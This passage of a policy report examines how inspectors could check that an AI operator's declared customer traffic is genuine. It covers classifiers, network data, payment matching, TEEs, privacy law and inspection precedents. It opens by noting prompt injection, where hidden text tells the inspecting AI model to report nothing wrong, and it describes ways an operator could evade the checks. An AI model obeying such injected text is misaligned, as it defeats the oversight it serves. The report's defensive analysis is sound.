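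A request could also contain hidden instructions telling the AI model that reads it to report that nothing is wrong. This is known as prompt injection, and Cankaya lists resistance to it among the unsolved problems.

### Estimating how much traffic is self-generated

Suppose the inspector's classifier catches 90% of self-generated requests and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If 5% of traffic is self-generated, a million requests include 50,000 self-generated ones, and the classifier flags 45,000 of them. It also flags 19,000 of the 950,000 genuine requests. In total, it flags 64,000 requests, or 6.4% of traffic, and about 70% of those flags are correct.

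The inspector sees only the 6.4%, but can work backwards from it. If *s* is the self-generated share, the flagged share is 0.90*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*). Setting this equal to 0.064 and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05,

or 5%. The inspector gets the right total without knowing which individual flags are correct. With a random sample of 3,000 requests instead of the full million, the estimate would usually fall between 4% and 6%.

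The calculation depends on knowing both error rates, and the operator can change the rate at which the classifier misses its prompts. Suppose the operator rewrites its prompts so that the classifier catches only 30% of them. The classifier now flags 3.4% of traffic, and the formula gives an estimate of 1.6%, although the true share is still 5%. If the operator gets the catch rate down to 2%, the classifier flags the operator's requests as often as genuine ones, and the estimate is zero even if the operator wrote half the traffic.

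Underestimating the classifier's false-positive rate can hurt an honest operator. If the classifier actually flags 3% of genuine requests, 1.1% of an operator's traffic would appear self-generated even when none of it is. At a site with 100,000 chips, that could look like 1,100 misdeclared chips. A commenter on Cankaya's draft argues that the false-positive rate limits what any investigator could conclude from a flag.

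Counting the flags on each account is of limited help, because the classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If they were, a genuine account with 1,000 requests would collect about 20 false flags, and an account with 900 flags would stand out immediately. But a 2% rate may mean that the classifier flags nearly everything from one genuine customer in fifty, such as the hospital that repeats its questions. The inspector would still have to contact the customer to find out whether the account is genuine.

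Keeping the classifier secret would make it harder for the operator to adapt to it. Keeping it secret is difficult in Cankaya's design, because computers on both sides run the screening and have to agree on the result. The operator would therefore probably see the program before the inspector used it. But the inspector could still run it on old requests, which the operator can no longer change.

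## Outside data on where traffic comes from

A customer's request usually crosses networks that other companies run before it reaches the operator. These companies' records of where connections to a service come from, called traffic origin data, would help an inspector because the operator doesn't write them. Network engineers and market researchers already use such records to measure the popularity of online services, but using them to check an AI operator's customers is only a proposal.

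### From a phone to a chip

Suppose a student types a question about a proof into a chatbot app.

1. The phone asks a DNS resolver, a directory that translates names into numerical addresses, where to find the chatbot's server. It remembers the answer for a while, so the next few questions may not need a lookup.
2. The phone opens an encrypted connection through its mobile internet provider. The provider knows the subscriber and the server's address. It can often read the server's name too, unless the phone and the server use a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, that hides it.
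3. A transit carrier, which links networks to one another, may carry the data part of the way. Large services often connect directly to internet providers and skip this step.
4. The public connection ends at a front-end server, which decrypts the request. The server may belong to the operator or to a content delivery network (CDN), a company that receives traffic for other companies' websites at many locations.
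5. The front end forwards the request over a new connection to a data centre with free capacity.
6. A gateway in the data centre passes it to a group of chips, which process it alongside other people's requests.

When a student pays through an app store, or a business buys through a cloud marketplace or a reseller, the store, marketplace or reseller also has a record of the purchase.

| Outside party | Source address | Account | Volume | Text |
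|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Yes | Its own subscriber, not the AI account | Bytes | Encrypted |
| Transit carrier | Yes, though many people may share it | No | Bytes, often estimated from a sample | Encrypted |
| CDN | Yes | Yes, if it decrypts the traffic | Requests and bytes | Readable if it decrypts the traffic |
| DNS resolver | Yes, or the address of another resolver | No | Lookups only | Never receives it |
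| App store | At download or purchase | The store account | Downloads and purchases | Never receives it |
| Cloud marketplace | Only if it also handles the requests | The billing account | Billed use | Only if it also handles the requests |
| Model reseller | Yes, for its direct customers | Yes | Requests and tokens | Passes through, but the reseller may not keep it |

Encryption leaves the size, timing and direction of the data visible. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) recorded these for nearly 10,000 sessions with AI models. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) cites studies that tried to use such patterns to reconstruct an assistant's responses or identify the type of prompt. An internet provider's records could therefore reveal more about the student than a list of connections would, but they wouldn't show whether the student or somebody else wanted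 the answer.

### Linking a connection to a chip

The student's provider can confirm that the phone exchanged 20 kilobytes with the front end at 7:04 p.m., but it can't tell which data centre processed the question, because the front end may serve several.

According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, some of the traffic entering a data centre comes from the operator's other sites and is typically still encrypted. A record made where traffic enters the data centre might therefore show only that the operator's front end in another city had sent something.

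Suppose an operator has two sites behind one front end, and the first site has enough chips to serve all the operator's customers. The operator could declare that the second site served half of them, while the chips there generated rollouts. The internet providers' records would be accurate but would not expose the false declaration, because only the operator's routing log links each connection to a site, and the operator can write that log to match the declaration.

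An inspector can limit this kind of cheating by adding up the requests that all sites declare and comparing the total with an outside count. If two sites each declare 10 million customer requests for March and an independent CDN counted 10 million in total, half of the declared requests have no outside origin. The comparison fails if an undeclared third site answers the customers and the declared sites log those requests as their own. A front end can send questions to chips elsewhere without the customer noticing, as in Anthropic's account of Moonshot.

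The CDN could strengthen the link by adding a random serial number to each request and keeping a copy. The number would travel with the request into the data centre, where network taps would include it in their commitments. When the inspector sampled that request, the CDN could confirm the number and the address the request came from. This would show that the request came from outside and reached the building, though not that the chips there answered it. The method would require changes to both the CDN and the taps, and an operator that ran its own front ends would have no outside company positioned to issue the numbers.

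### Why bytes are a poor measure of work

AI services that handle text move very little data for the computing they do. The insurance firm's 1.2 million requests in March averaged about 3,333 tokens each. We assume that 3,000 of these tokens are the claim to summarise and 333 are the summary.

Bouazizi reports that chat requests took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token in tests for 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. At 5 bytes per token, each claim takes 15 kilobytes. The summary adds about 1.3 kilobytes, at four bytes per token, if the service sends it in one piece. The month's total is about 20 gigabytes, as much as nine hours of video at 5 megabits per second.

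If the service instead streams the summary to the firm as the model writes it, each small piece needs its own packaging. Bouazizi reports 398 to 440 bytes per output token with streaming, about twice what the fingerprinting paper assumed. At 420 bytes per token, the same month's work produces about 186 gigabytes of traffic, more than nine times as much as without streaming, although the chips do the same calculations.

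Chips can also do much more work without any increase in the data visible from an outside network. For example, a model may generate 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before it writes a 333-token summary.

Volume also depends heavily on the type of content. Nguyen and colleagues found that text exchanges moved far less data than exchanges involving images. In Ericsson's 2025 measurements of mobile traffic, reported by RCR Wireless, ChatGPT accounted for 60% of AI traffic, the design tool Canva for 25% and Google's Gemini for 7%. Canva's large share probably reflects the size of its images, and an inspector couldn't infer from it how many chips Canva used.

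Generative AI accounted for only 0.06% of the data in the network that Ericsson (2025) measured. The share may well have grown since. AppLogic Networks' *2026 Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2026) puts growth in AI traffic at 90% on fixed networks and 80% on mobile ones. But AppLogic sells traffic-analysis tools, and its growth figures don't show how large AI traffic has become.

An inspector would learn more from the number of distinct sources. If an operator claims two million home users, its front end should receive connections from a great many homes and phones across many internet providers. Self-generated requests from one office would come from a few addresses unless the operator disguised their origin.

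However, as in an account audit, the inspector also needs to know each source's share of the tokens, because even at a service with two million genuine home users, one rented server could account for half the tokens. Outside networks can't measure that share for encrypted traffic, but a CDN or reseller could report how many requests or tokens it handles.

Counting connections instead of sources would cause other errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that a program calling a model directly used one connection to the provider, while a browser used several for the same prompt. In their coding test, one instruction from a person led an agent to send 24 prompts over 15 minutes. Many connection attempts don't come from customers. Cloudflare, which runs a large CDN, said it had blocked over 197 billion potential attack requests against generative AI sites in a year.

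### From an address to a person

An internet address identifies a point on a network, and the number of people behind it can vary from none to thousands.

Mobile providers often put many phones behind one public address because IPv4 addresses are scarce, so a thousand students could look like one source. To work out which phone sent a question, the mobile provider needs the exact time and usually the port number, which the AI service may not have kept. Virtual private networks (VPNs) have a similar effect because the AI service receives the address of the VPN's server, which many unconnected people may be using, perhaps from another country.

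IPv6, the newer address format, causes the opposite problem, because a single home connection commonly receives a block of at least 2⁶⁴ addresses. An operator with one such connection could use a new address for each of the eight million rollouts in the earlier example without going through anyone else's network. The inspector should therefore count blocks rather than individual addresses, although a customer's block can change when their router reconnects.

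Residential proxies are harder to deal with. These services route traffic through home internet connections, sometimes without the residents' knowledge. If the operator sent its own requests this way, the inspector would see traffic from ordinary homes in many cities, and the homes' internet providers would truthfully confirm that the addresses belong to residential customers.

This disguise is cheap for text requests because text uses little data. If a proxy service charged an illustrative $5 per gigabyte, carrying the 160 gigabytes of rollouts from the earlier example would cost about $800, plus a little for the prompts. Streaming the answers at 400 bytes per token would raise the volume to 16,000 gigabytes and the cost to $80,000, so the operator would send each answer in one piece. By comparison, the circular payments in the earlier example cost about $650,000 to hide 10,000 chips for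 a month. An inspector should therefore give much less weight to a list of home IP addresses than to payments from independent customers.

Response times can reveal some proxies. A front end can separately measure the response times of the machine at the other end of the network connection and the program that holds the encryption keys. If a proxy in a student's home responds in 20 milliseconds but the program takes 180, the program is probably somewhere else. However, many honest VPN users would show the same gap, and the inspector would need to get the measurements from an independent CDN.

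Business customers rarely connect from homes or phones. The insurance firm may run its software on servers it rents from a cloud company, in which case all 1.2 million requests come from the cloud company's addresses. Those addresses don't show whether an insurer, a shell company or the operator rented the servers. If the cloud company is also the operator, the requests may never leave its network, and in that case no outside carrier will have a record of them.

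The same thing happens when a tutoring company builds an app on somebody else's model. The pupils' internet providers see connections to the tutoring company, while the operator sees requests from the company's servers. The inspector would have to ask the tutoring company for its figures and could compare them with app-store downloads.

### What advertising auditors do

Online advertising has a similar problem, because advertisers pay for views and programs can generate fake ones. The Media Rating Council, a US body that sets standards for measuring audiences, divides invalid traffic into general and sophisticated. Measurement companies can find general invalid traffic with routine checks, such as comparing it against lists of known data-centre addresses and of programs that identify themselves as bots. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis to find, and includes traffic from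 hijacked devices and from bots that imitate people.

An AI inspector can use the deeper analysis but not the list of data-centre addresses. Advertisers can exclude servers without losing sales, because servers don't buy the advertised products. But customers of an AI service routinely send requests from servers, so excluding those addresses would remove much of its genuine business.

According to an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in 2018, the people behind an advertising fraud known as Methbot rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centres and leased more than 650,000 internet addresses, about 340 per server. They registered the addresses falsely to make them look like they belonged to home subscribers of various internet providers. To imitate human viewers, their software simulated mouse movements and stopped videos partway through. Businesses paid more than $7 million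 for advertisements that nobody saw.

An inspector who relied on the public register of addresses would have counted hundreds of thousands of homes. Asking the named internet providers whether these were their subscribers could have exposed the lie, just as asking the banks exposed Wirecard's. This check works only if the provider is independent of the operator's state and the law lets it answer. Even then, it would have failed against 3ve, another scheme in the same indictment, which used more than 1.7 million infected computers belonging to real people and businesses, because the providers would have confirmed them as subscribers.

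Commercial filters also miss simpler cases. The research firm Adalytics reported in March 2025 that ads had been shown to bots that openly identified themselves and ran in known data centres, even though the advertisers were paying verification companies to prevent this. DoubleVerify, one of those companies, disputed the findings. Adalytics studied particular bots that it could identify, so its results don't give an error rate for all traffic, which would require knowing how many bots went unnoticed.

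An inspector could measure the error rates for AI traffic in a trial. One team would send requests to a cooperating service through proxies, rented servers and ordinary phones, and a second team would try to sort them using only outside data. The trial should include real business customers and VPN users, to measure how often the second team wrongly flags legitimate traffic. As with the classifier for prompts, the miss rate would apply only to the disguises the first team had thought of.

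### Public measurements of AI services

Several companies publish figures on the use of AI services. Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, and ranks services by the lookups it receives. Its Radar website has offered these rankings daily through a data interface since early 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare has a wide view of the internet, averaging 81 million web requests and about 67 million DNS queries per second, according to *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025).

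Such rankings can show a change in popularity without the AI company's help. Cloudflare's *ChatGPT's rivals, Kwai's quiet rise* (2025) reports that the Chinese service DeepSeek rose from outside the top 20 AI services to third place between 28 January and 3 February 2025. Claude ranked markedly higher on weekdays, which fits its use in offices. If an operator's rank and app downloads stayed flat during a month in which it declared that its customers had doubled, the inspector would have reason to ask where the new customers came from.

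However, the rankings are relative and don't show traffic volumes. Cloudflare warns that a service can fall in rank just because others grew faster. DNS data also miss most of the activity of business software. If the insurance firm's server cached each lookup result for five minutes, it would make at most 288 lookups a day, or 8,928 in March, for its 1.2 million requests. Those lookups might go to a resolver that Cloudflare doesn't run, in which case Cloudflare would count none of them.

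A domain name can also point to the wrong service. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao ranked seventh among AI services in Australia, although ByteDance offers it under another name outside China. Cloudflare thinks the international version may share some of Doubao's infrastructure. Willison suspects that Gemini is undercounted, because people who use it on Google's main site wouldn't look up Gemini's own address.

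Resellers' records are more useful to an inspector because they include token counts. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter's records show the time of each request, the model, the company that ran it and the number of tokens. An inspector could ask OpenRouter how many tokens it bought from an operator in a given month and compare the answer with the operator's log.

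The researchers never saw the text of the requests. OpenRouter's own software sorted about 0.25% of prompts by subject, using up to the first 1,000 characters of each. Customers who agreed to share data for analysis received a discount. The study used billing locations to locate customers instead of IP addresses, because IP-based locations are typically imprecise or anonymised. Billing locations can also be wrong when a company pays for staff in several countries.

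OpenRouter's records cover only the requests that pass through it, and even 100 trillion tokens is small compared with what a large data centre can generate. At the fingerprinting paper's assumed rate of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would generate that many in under six days, or in about two months at a tenth of that rate. OpenRouter's total covers roughly two years and includes the tokens in customers' prompts, which take less computation than the tokens a model generates.

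## Protecting trade secrets and users' privacy

Every check described so far exposes trade secrets or users' private information. An invoice shows what an insurance firm pays per token, which the operator's competitors would like to know, and a prompt may contain a patient's diagnosis. An inspector who works for a rival state may want such information for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

| Evidence | Customers | Prices | Models | Individuals | Who learns it |
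|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Names and spending | Price per token, once matched with usage | Little beyond sales volume | Name and subscription | The inspector. The bank also learns which customers interest the inspector |
| Account audits | Names, contacts and purposes | Only if the inspector asks | Which model each customer uses | Identity and habits | The inspector. The operator may learn whom the inspector picked |
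| Sampled requests and responses | Documents and code in the prompts | Nothing | Answers, settings and hidden instructions. Re-execution also needs the weights | Health, money or family matters, even without a name | Screening computers alone, or human readers |
| Traffic origin data | Which companies connect, and when | Nothing | Timing and length of answers | Rough location and daily routine | The inspector and the network company |

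Two kinds of evidence together can reveal more about a user than either does alone. Suppose the inspector has a user's question about a tumour and the exact time it was sent, but not the sender's name. An internet provider's list of homes connected to the service at that second could narrow the sender down to a few households. To prevent this, an agreement could give the two records to separate teams or round the times to the nearest hour. With rounded times, the inspector could still compare monthly totals but could not match a sampled request to a particular outside connection.

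### Laws on giving data to an inspector

An operator that wants to cooperate may break the law by doing so. States can change their laws when they join an agreement, so existing rules mainly show what they would have to change.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Replacing a name with a code doesn't take a record outside the law if the operator can still link the code to the person. Any use of such data needs one of six lawful bases, and four of them might fit an inspection:

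- **Consent.** Users must be free to refuse, so the inspector would see only the requests of people who agreed. Invented customers would always agree.
- **A legal obligation or a public task.** These are two separate bases, and either must rest on EU law or a member state's law. A demand from a foreign inspector is not enough, but a law that puts the agreement into effect could be.
- **Legitimate interests.** The operator must weigh its reasons against the users' rights, and a regulator or court may later disagree with the result.

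Health data and a few other sensitive categories need an additional justification, and a random sample of chatbot conversations will almost certainly contain some.

Sending the data abroad must meet separate conditions. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, unless the transfer qualifies on other grounds. Viewing data from another country can also count as a transfer. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and the company had not shown that the data were adequately protected there.

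China's rules are stricter about who receives the data. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The ban covers all data, including prices, server logs and model weights. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan and the loss of a business licence. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same condition for personal information. Inspectors from a treaty body might not count as law enforcement, but general restrictions on sending personal information abroad would still apply. An agreement would need a standing approval, because if China approved each sample separately, it could refuse the ones that looked bad for the operator.

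The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents. One exception is consent from the sender or the intended recipient. It is unsettled how this applies to a chatbot, since the AI company could argue that it is the recipient. Another exception covers orders from foreign governments that have a special agreement with the United States, but those orders must concern serious crime and identify a specific person or account, so they can't authorize random sampling.

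The act treats customer records, such as names and billing details, differently. A company may give these to anyone except a "governmental entity", defined as a US federal, state or local body. Under this act, an American operator could therefore volunteer its customer list to a Chinese inspector more easily than to its own government, but other US rules restrict China's access to large collections of sensitive personal data.

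Contracts can also prevent disclosure. Some AI companies offer business customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep prompts and answers after the service has replied. An inspector might hold a commitment to such a request, but the operator would have no text to check against it, so sampling could not verify these customers' share of a site's compute. The customers could keep the text themselves and produce it when the inspector asks, or the operator could run the checks within minutes and then delete everything. With the second option, inspectors could not recheck the text years later with better software.

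### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A US copyright case has tested whether an AI company must hand over a large sample of private conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and the courts have combined its case with similar ones from other news organisations and authors. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

OpenAI and the news organisations first argued about the size of the sample. According to OpenAI (2025), the news organisations proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later 120 million, before settling for the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 (Anderson Kill, *Special Edition*, 2025). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The news organisations themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations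 were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang directed OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details. She held that OpenAI had not explained why this "de-identification" and the case's existing confidentiality order failed to protect users. She also cited a case in which Anthropic had handed over a full sample of 5 million records.

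OpenAI objected that removing names and contact details leaves private content behind, such as a user's description of their finances or immigration status. It added that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, and that the judge had ignored the proposal to search for relevant conversations and use classifiers to analyse the rest.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) says Stein relied on the reduced sample, the de-identification and the confidentiality order as safeguards. Conversations without the plaintiffs' articles also mattered, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about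 the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company has complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant data.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brein and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The News Plaintiffs (2026) claim in their motion, among other things, that they had to accept the 20 million logs because OpenAI misdescribed stores of logs that were already de-identified and searchable. OpenAI denies misrepresenting what it could search, Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the sanctions. In November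 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026) said that nobody expected that ruling before 2027.

An inspector could cite the case to argue for a full random sample, because an operator that chose which conversations were relevant could leave out the ones that would expose it. The inspector would also need far fewer conversations than the newspapers did. By late October 2025, OpenAI had spent two and a half months processing and de-identifying its 20 million conversations. At that rate, the 3,000 requests in the earlier sampling example would take less than an hour, once the processing system existed.

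However, de-identification removes the sender's identity, which is what the inspector wants to check. The operator could replace each name with a code and reveal the name only if the request failed a check. The operator would have to fix the list linking codes to names with a commitment before the inspector drew the sample. Otherwise, it could later assign a suspicious request to a cooperative customer. A commitment to the full inventory of logs would also have prevented much of the argument over which records OpenAI had.

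The confidentiality order is harder to reproduce between states. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, it forbids recipients to share the material without permission or use it commercially. A US court can punish a lawyer who breaks the order, but no court could punish a foreign intelligence service for doing so.

### Releasing only a verdict

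In Cankaya's design, the text of a sampled request never leaves an isolated room at the data centre, and only a verdict in an agreed format comes out. Cankaya rules out removing confidential data, even if it is encrypted. The inspector's staff could also pose a risk to the operator, so the design has inspectors from diverse backgrounds watch one another.

If each verdict is a pass or fail, 3,000 verdicts a day amount to 375 bytes, far too little to smuggle out a model. But even one verdict could reveal something sensitive if the inspector could choose any screening program. For example, the inspector could use one to check whether a sampled prompt mentions a particular fighter aircraft. The operator therefore has to approve the screening programs as well as the format of the verdicts.

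The inspector gives up the chance to notice something unexpected, because a program detects only what its programmers anticipated. A person reading 3,000 requests might see that dozens of supposed customers make the same odd spelling mistake. A failed check is also hard to interpret from outside the room. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until they can attribute the failure to cheating or a fault.

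Account audits can't work entirely inside the room, because the inspector has to telephone customers. But the room's computers could limit how many names get out by holding the full customer list, drawing accounts at random and releasing only those. For the site with 100,000 chips, that would be at most 149 names per audit, out of perhaps a million.

Cankaya wants the whole system, which nobody has built, to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

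### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how someone elsewhere can verify what software a TEE is running, a process called remote attestation. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to that chip. The person verifying can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.

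An operator could run its entire service inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The inspector would learn from the attestation that the declared model, screening program and log were in use, without seeing any prompts. This could also keep the operator from training on its customers' conversations, because it couldn't read them. However, the operator could still pose as a customer and receive answers like any other customer.

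The protection depends on the software as well as the chip. A program inside a TEE can send every prompt to another server, and the attestation will still be valid because it only confirms which program is running. Someone must therefore review the code, but the operator may consider parts of it a trade secret.

TEEs are already in commercial use, and Gloria Z points to AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp as examples. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, by Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), adds a record that users can inspect. Before any data derived from a user's prompt leaves the TEE, the system logs exactly what it will send, to whom and why. In a test on an NVIDIA H100 chip, with software agents that often call outside services, this logging added 0.44% to the time per task. That figure excludes the time added by running in a TEE.

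Such a log would let users see what data about them an inspector had received. But if the operator were posing as some of those users, it would learn which of its fake requests the inspector had sampled. The system could delay log entries until the inspection was over.

### Could rivals trust the same chips?

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that certifies the chip's key. The best-known suppliers, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are American. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that the US government had not obtained a signing key or ordered a hidden weakness. An American inspector would have the same problem with a Chinese chip.

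Cankaya considers this trust unlikely between adversaries. Cankaya's design treats a chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it made and assembled it domestically. Gloria Z is more hopeful about building on commercial TEEs because companies already have a financial reason to improve them. But Gloria Z calls the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem. Shiina and colleagues assume that the manufacturers are honest, which is reasonable for a company's customers but doesn't settle whether states can trust them.

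An operator with physical control of the machines may also be able to extract their secret keys. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and extracted keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which an operator could use to sign a false report about its software. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack. A TEE in an unguarded building would therefore give an inspector little assurance, even if the manufacturer were honest.

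In Cankaya's alternative, each side brings a computer it trusts, and both computers run the same check. Neither side has to trust the other's chip to compute correctly, because a false result would produce a disagreement. The operator still has to be sure that the inspector's computer can't transmit what it has seen, so the design relies on isolation, guards and sensors. This is an advantage only if a room's isolation is easier to verify than a chip. It probably is, because people can examine cables and walls, while an advanced chip has billions of components too small to check one by one. But guards would have to watch the room for as long as the agreement lasted.

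Ansari considers 20 ways to govern AI after training. He finds that 15 already have a commercial basis, but rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

### Matching payments without sharing customer lists

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common while keeping the rest hidden. An inspector could use it to check whether the operator's invoices match the bank's transfers without seeing either list.

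Simply exchanging fingerprints of the entries would not be private. A ten-digit account number has 10 billion possible values, and a fast computer can fingerprint all of them and look for matches. A common solution gives each side a secret number:

1. The operator turns each invoice *x*, consisting of the payer's account, the date and the amount, into a number *h*(*x*). It raises this to its secret power *a* and sends *h*(*x*)ᵃ to the bank.
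2. The bank raises each value to its own secret power *b*, shuffles the results and gives the inspector *h*(*x*)ᵃᵇ.
3. The bank also sends the operator *h*(*y*)ᵇ for each transfer *y*. The operator raises these to the power *a*, shuffles them and gives the inspector *h*(*y*)ᵇᵃ.
4. The inspector counts the values that appear in both lists. The order of the powers doesn't matter, so the same payment produces the same value in each.

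The calculation uses arithmetic that nobody can feasibly reverse to find *a* or *b*. If 9,700 of 10,000 invoices match, the inspector knows that 300 need an explanation, and the operator can reveal only those 300.

The matching takes little computation. Kolesnikov, Kumaresan and colleagues reported in 2016 that a faster method matched two lists of about a million entries each in 3.8 seconds. That version assumes that both sides follow the steps honestly, and protecting against cheating takes more computation. Google published software in 2019 that can also add up an amount attached to each match, so the inspector could learn the total value of the matched records. Using these methods on an AI operator's invoices is still a proposal. The records would need consistent formats, since one misrecorded date would prevent a match.

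Private matching can't show whether the customer was spending its own money, so a shell company's payment will still match. The inspector could run a second comparison, between the operator's customers and the accounts that the operator's suppliers have paid. Even one match would justify opening the records involved. However, each supplier's bank would have to take part, and an operator could break the link by passing the money through an extra company.

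### Proofs and anonymous credentials

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify statements about records without revealing them. For example, an operator could prove that the chip-hours in its committed customer list add up to the declared total without revealing any account. This is much easier than the proofs of a model's answers described earlier, but it would not show that the customers on the list are real.

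Anonymous credentials can show that many different people are behind the traffic. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that its holder can use only a fixed number of times per period, such as a month. A bank or identity service checks a person's identity once and signs a secret number on their device without seeing the number. To use the AI service, the device creates a serial number from the secret, the current month and a counter. It also proves that the bank or identity service signed the secret and that the counter is within the limit, without revealing the secret or the counter. Using the same counter value twice in a month produces the same serial number, so the AI service can reject the repeat. If no counter value is reused, nobody can tell which requests came from the same person.

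Suppose the limit is a million tokens per person each month. The eight million rollouts in the earlier example total 40 billion tokens, so the operator would need 40,000 people's credentials. If people lent theirs for $5 a month, that would cost $200,000. The price isn't prohibitive, but recruiting 40,000 people without anyone reporting it would be difficult.

The inspector would learn that the number of distinct people registered was large enough to account for the traffic, but couldn't interview any of them about why they wanted the answers. The per-person limit also doesn't suit companies. The insurance firm in the earlier example used 4 billion tokens in March, as much as 4,000 people at the limit. A sensible approach would be to use anonymous credentials for private individuals, who have the most to lose from being identified, and named audits for large business accounts.

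### What states accept in chemical and nuclear inspections

States have already agreed to inspections of sites that contain military and commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a member to request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state can limit what inspectors see, which is called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict the analysis of a chemical sample to whether listed chemicals are present, much as only a verdict would leave Cankaya's isolated room. Inspectors may choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

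The convention also requires the inspectorate to classify confidential information and requires its staff to sign secrecy agreements. An AI agreement could copy these rules almost directly. But no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access remains untested in the situation negotiators designed it for. The convention's routine inspections of chemical plants are a better-tested precedent.

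Nuclear inspections strike a similar balance. Under the Additional Protocol, which many states have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state can ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, but the agency must still be able to give credible assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An AI agreement needs a similar minimum level of access, because otherwise an operator could withhold every customer list by calling it a trade secret.

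Nuclear inspectors and warhead owners faced the problem of shared hardware decades ago. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the owner can't let anyone see the detailed radiation measurements, which would reveal the warhead's design. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an "information barrier", equipment that takes the measurements and shows only a red or green light. Britain and Norway later built one together. To gain confidence in such a device, the parties can make several copies and let the inspector choose which one to use and which to take apart. These projects produced working demonstrations, but no arms treaty has relied on them. The method suits simple, purpose-built electronics better than the chips needed to re-execute a large model.

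Owners of secret sites have reason to worry about deliberate spying as well as accidental leaks. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. An operator could cite this episode to refuse an inspector's equipment, whether or not the operator had anything to hide.

AI inspections would also involve people who have no part in the agreement. A chemical company can decide which documents to cover before inspectors arrive, but chatbot users won't know when an inspector will sample their conversations. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, reports that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September, alleging that outside companies reviewed conversations without users' consent. An agreement that allowed human inspectors to read samples would probably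 face the same objection.

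## When the state controls the companies, banks and networks

Evidence from banks, identity services, internet carriers and customers is useful because the operator doesn't control them, but its government might. Cankaya plans for a worst case in which a government and all its domestic companies act as one party, and Scher and Thiergart allow for a state that spends billions of dollars to get around the checks. Few governments could make every bank and phone company lie for years, but an inspector who can't tell which governments could do so has to plan for it.

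### Which witnesses remain independent

Suppose the operator's government invented the insurance firm from the earlier example. The bank truthfully confirms a $20,000 payment, which the government funded. The company register lists an insurer with directors and an address. The internet provider confirms the connection. When the inspector independently looks up the firm's number and calls it, someone answers and describes the claims software. The inspector has followed every rule of external confirmation and still can't tell whether the firm is real.

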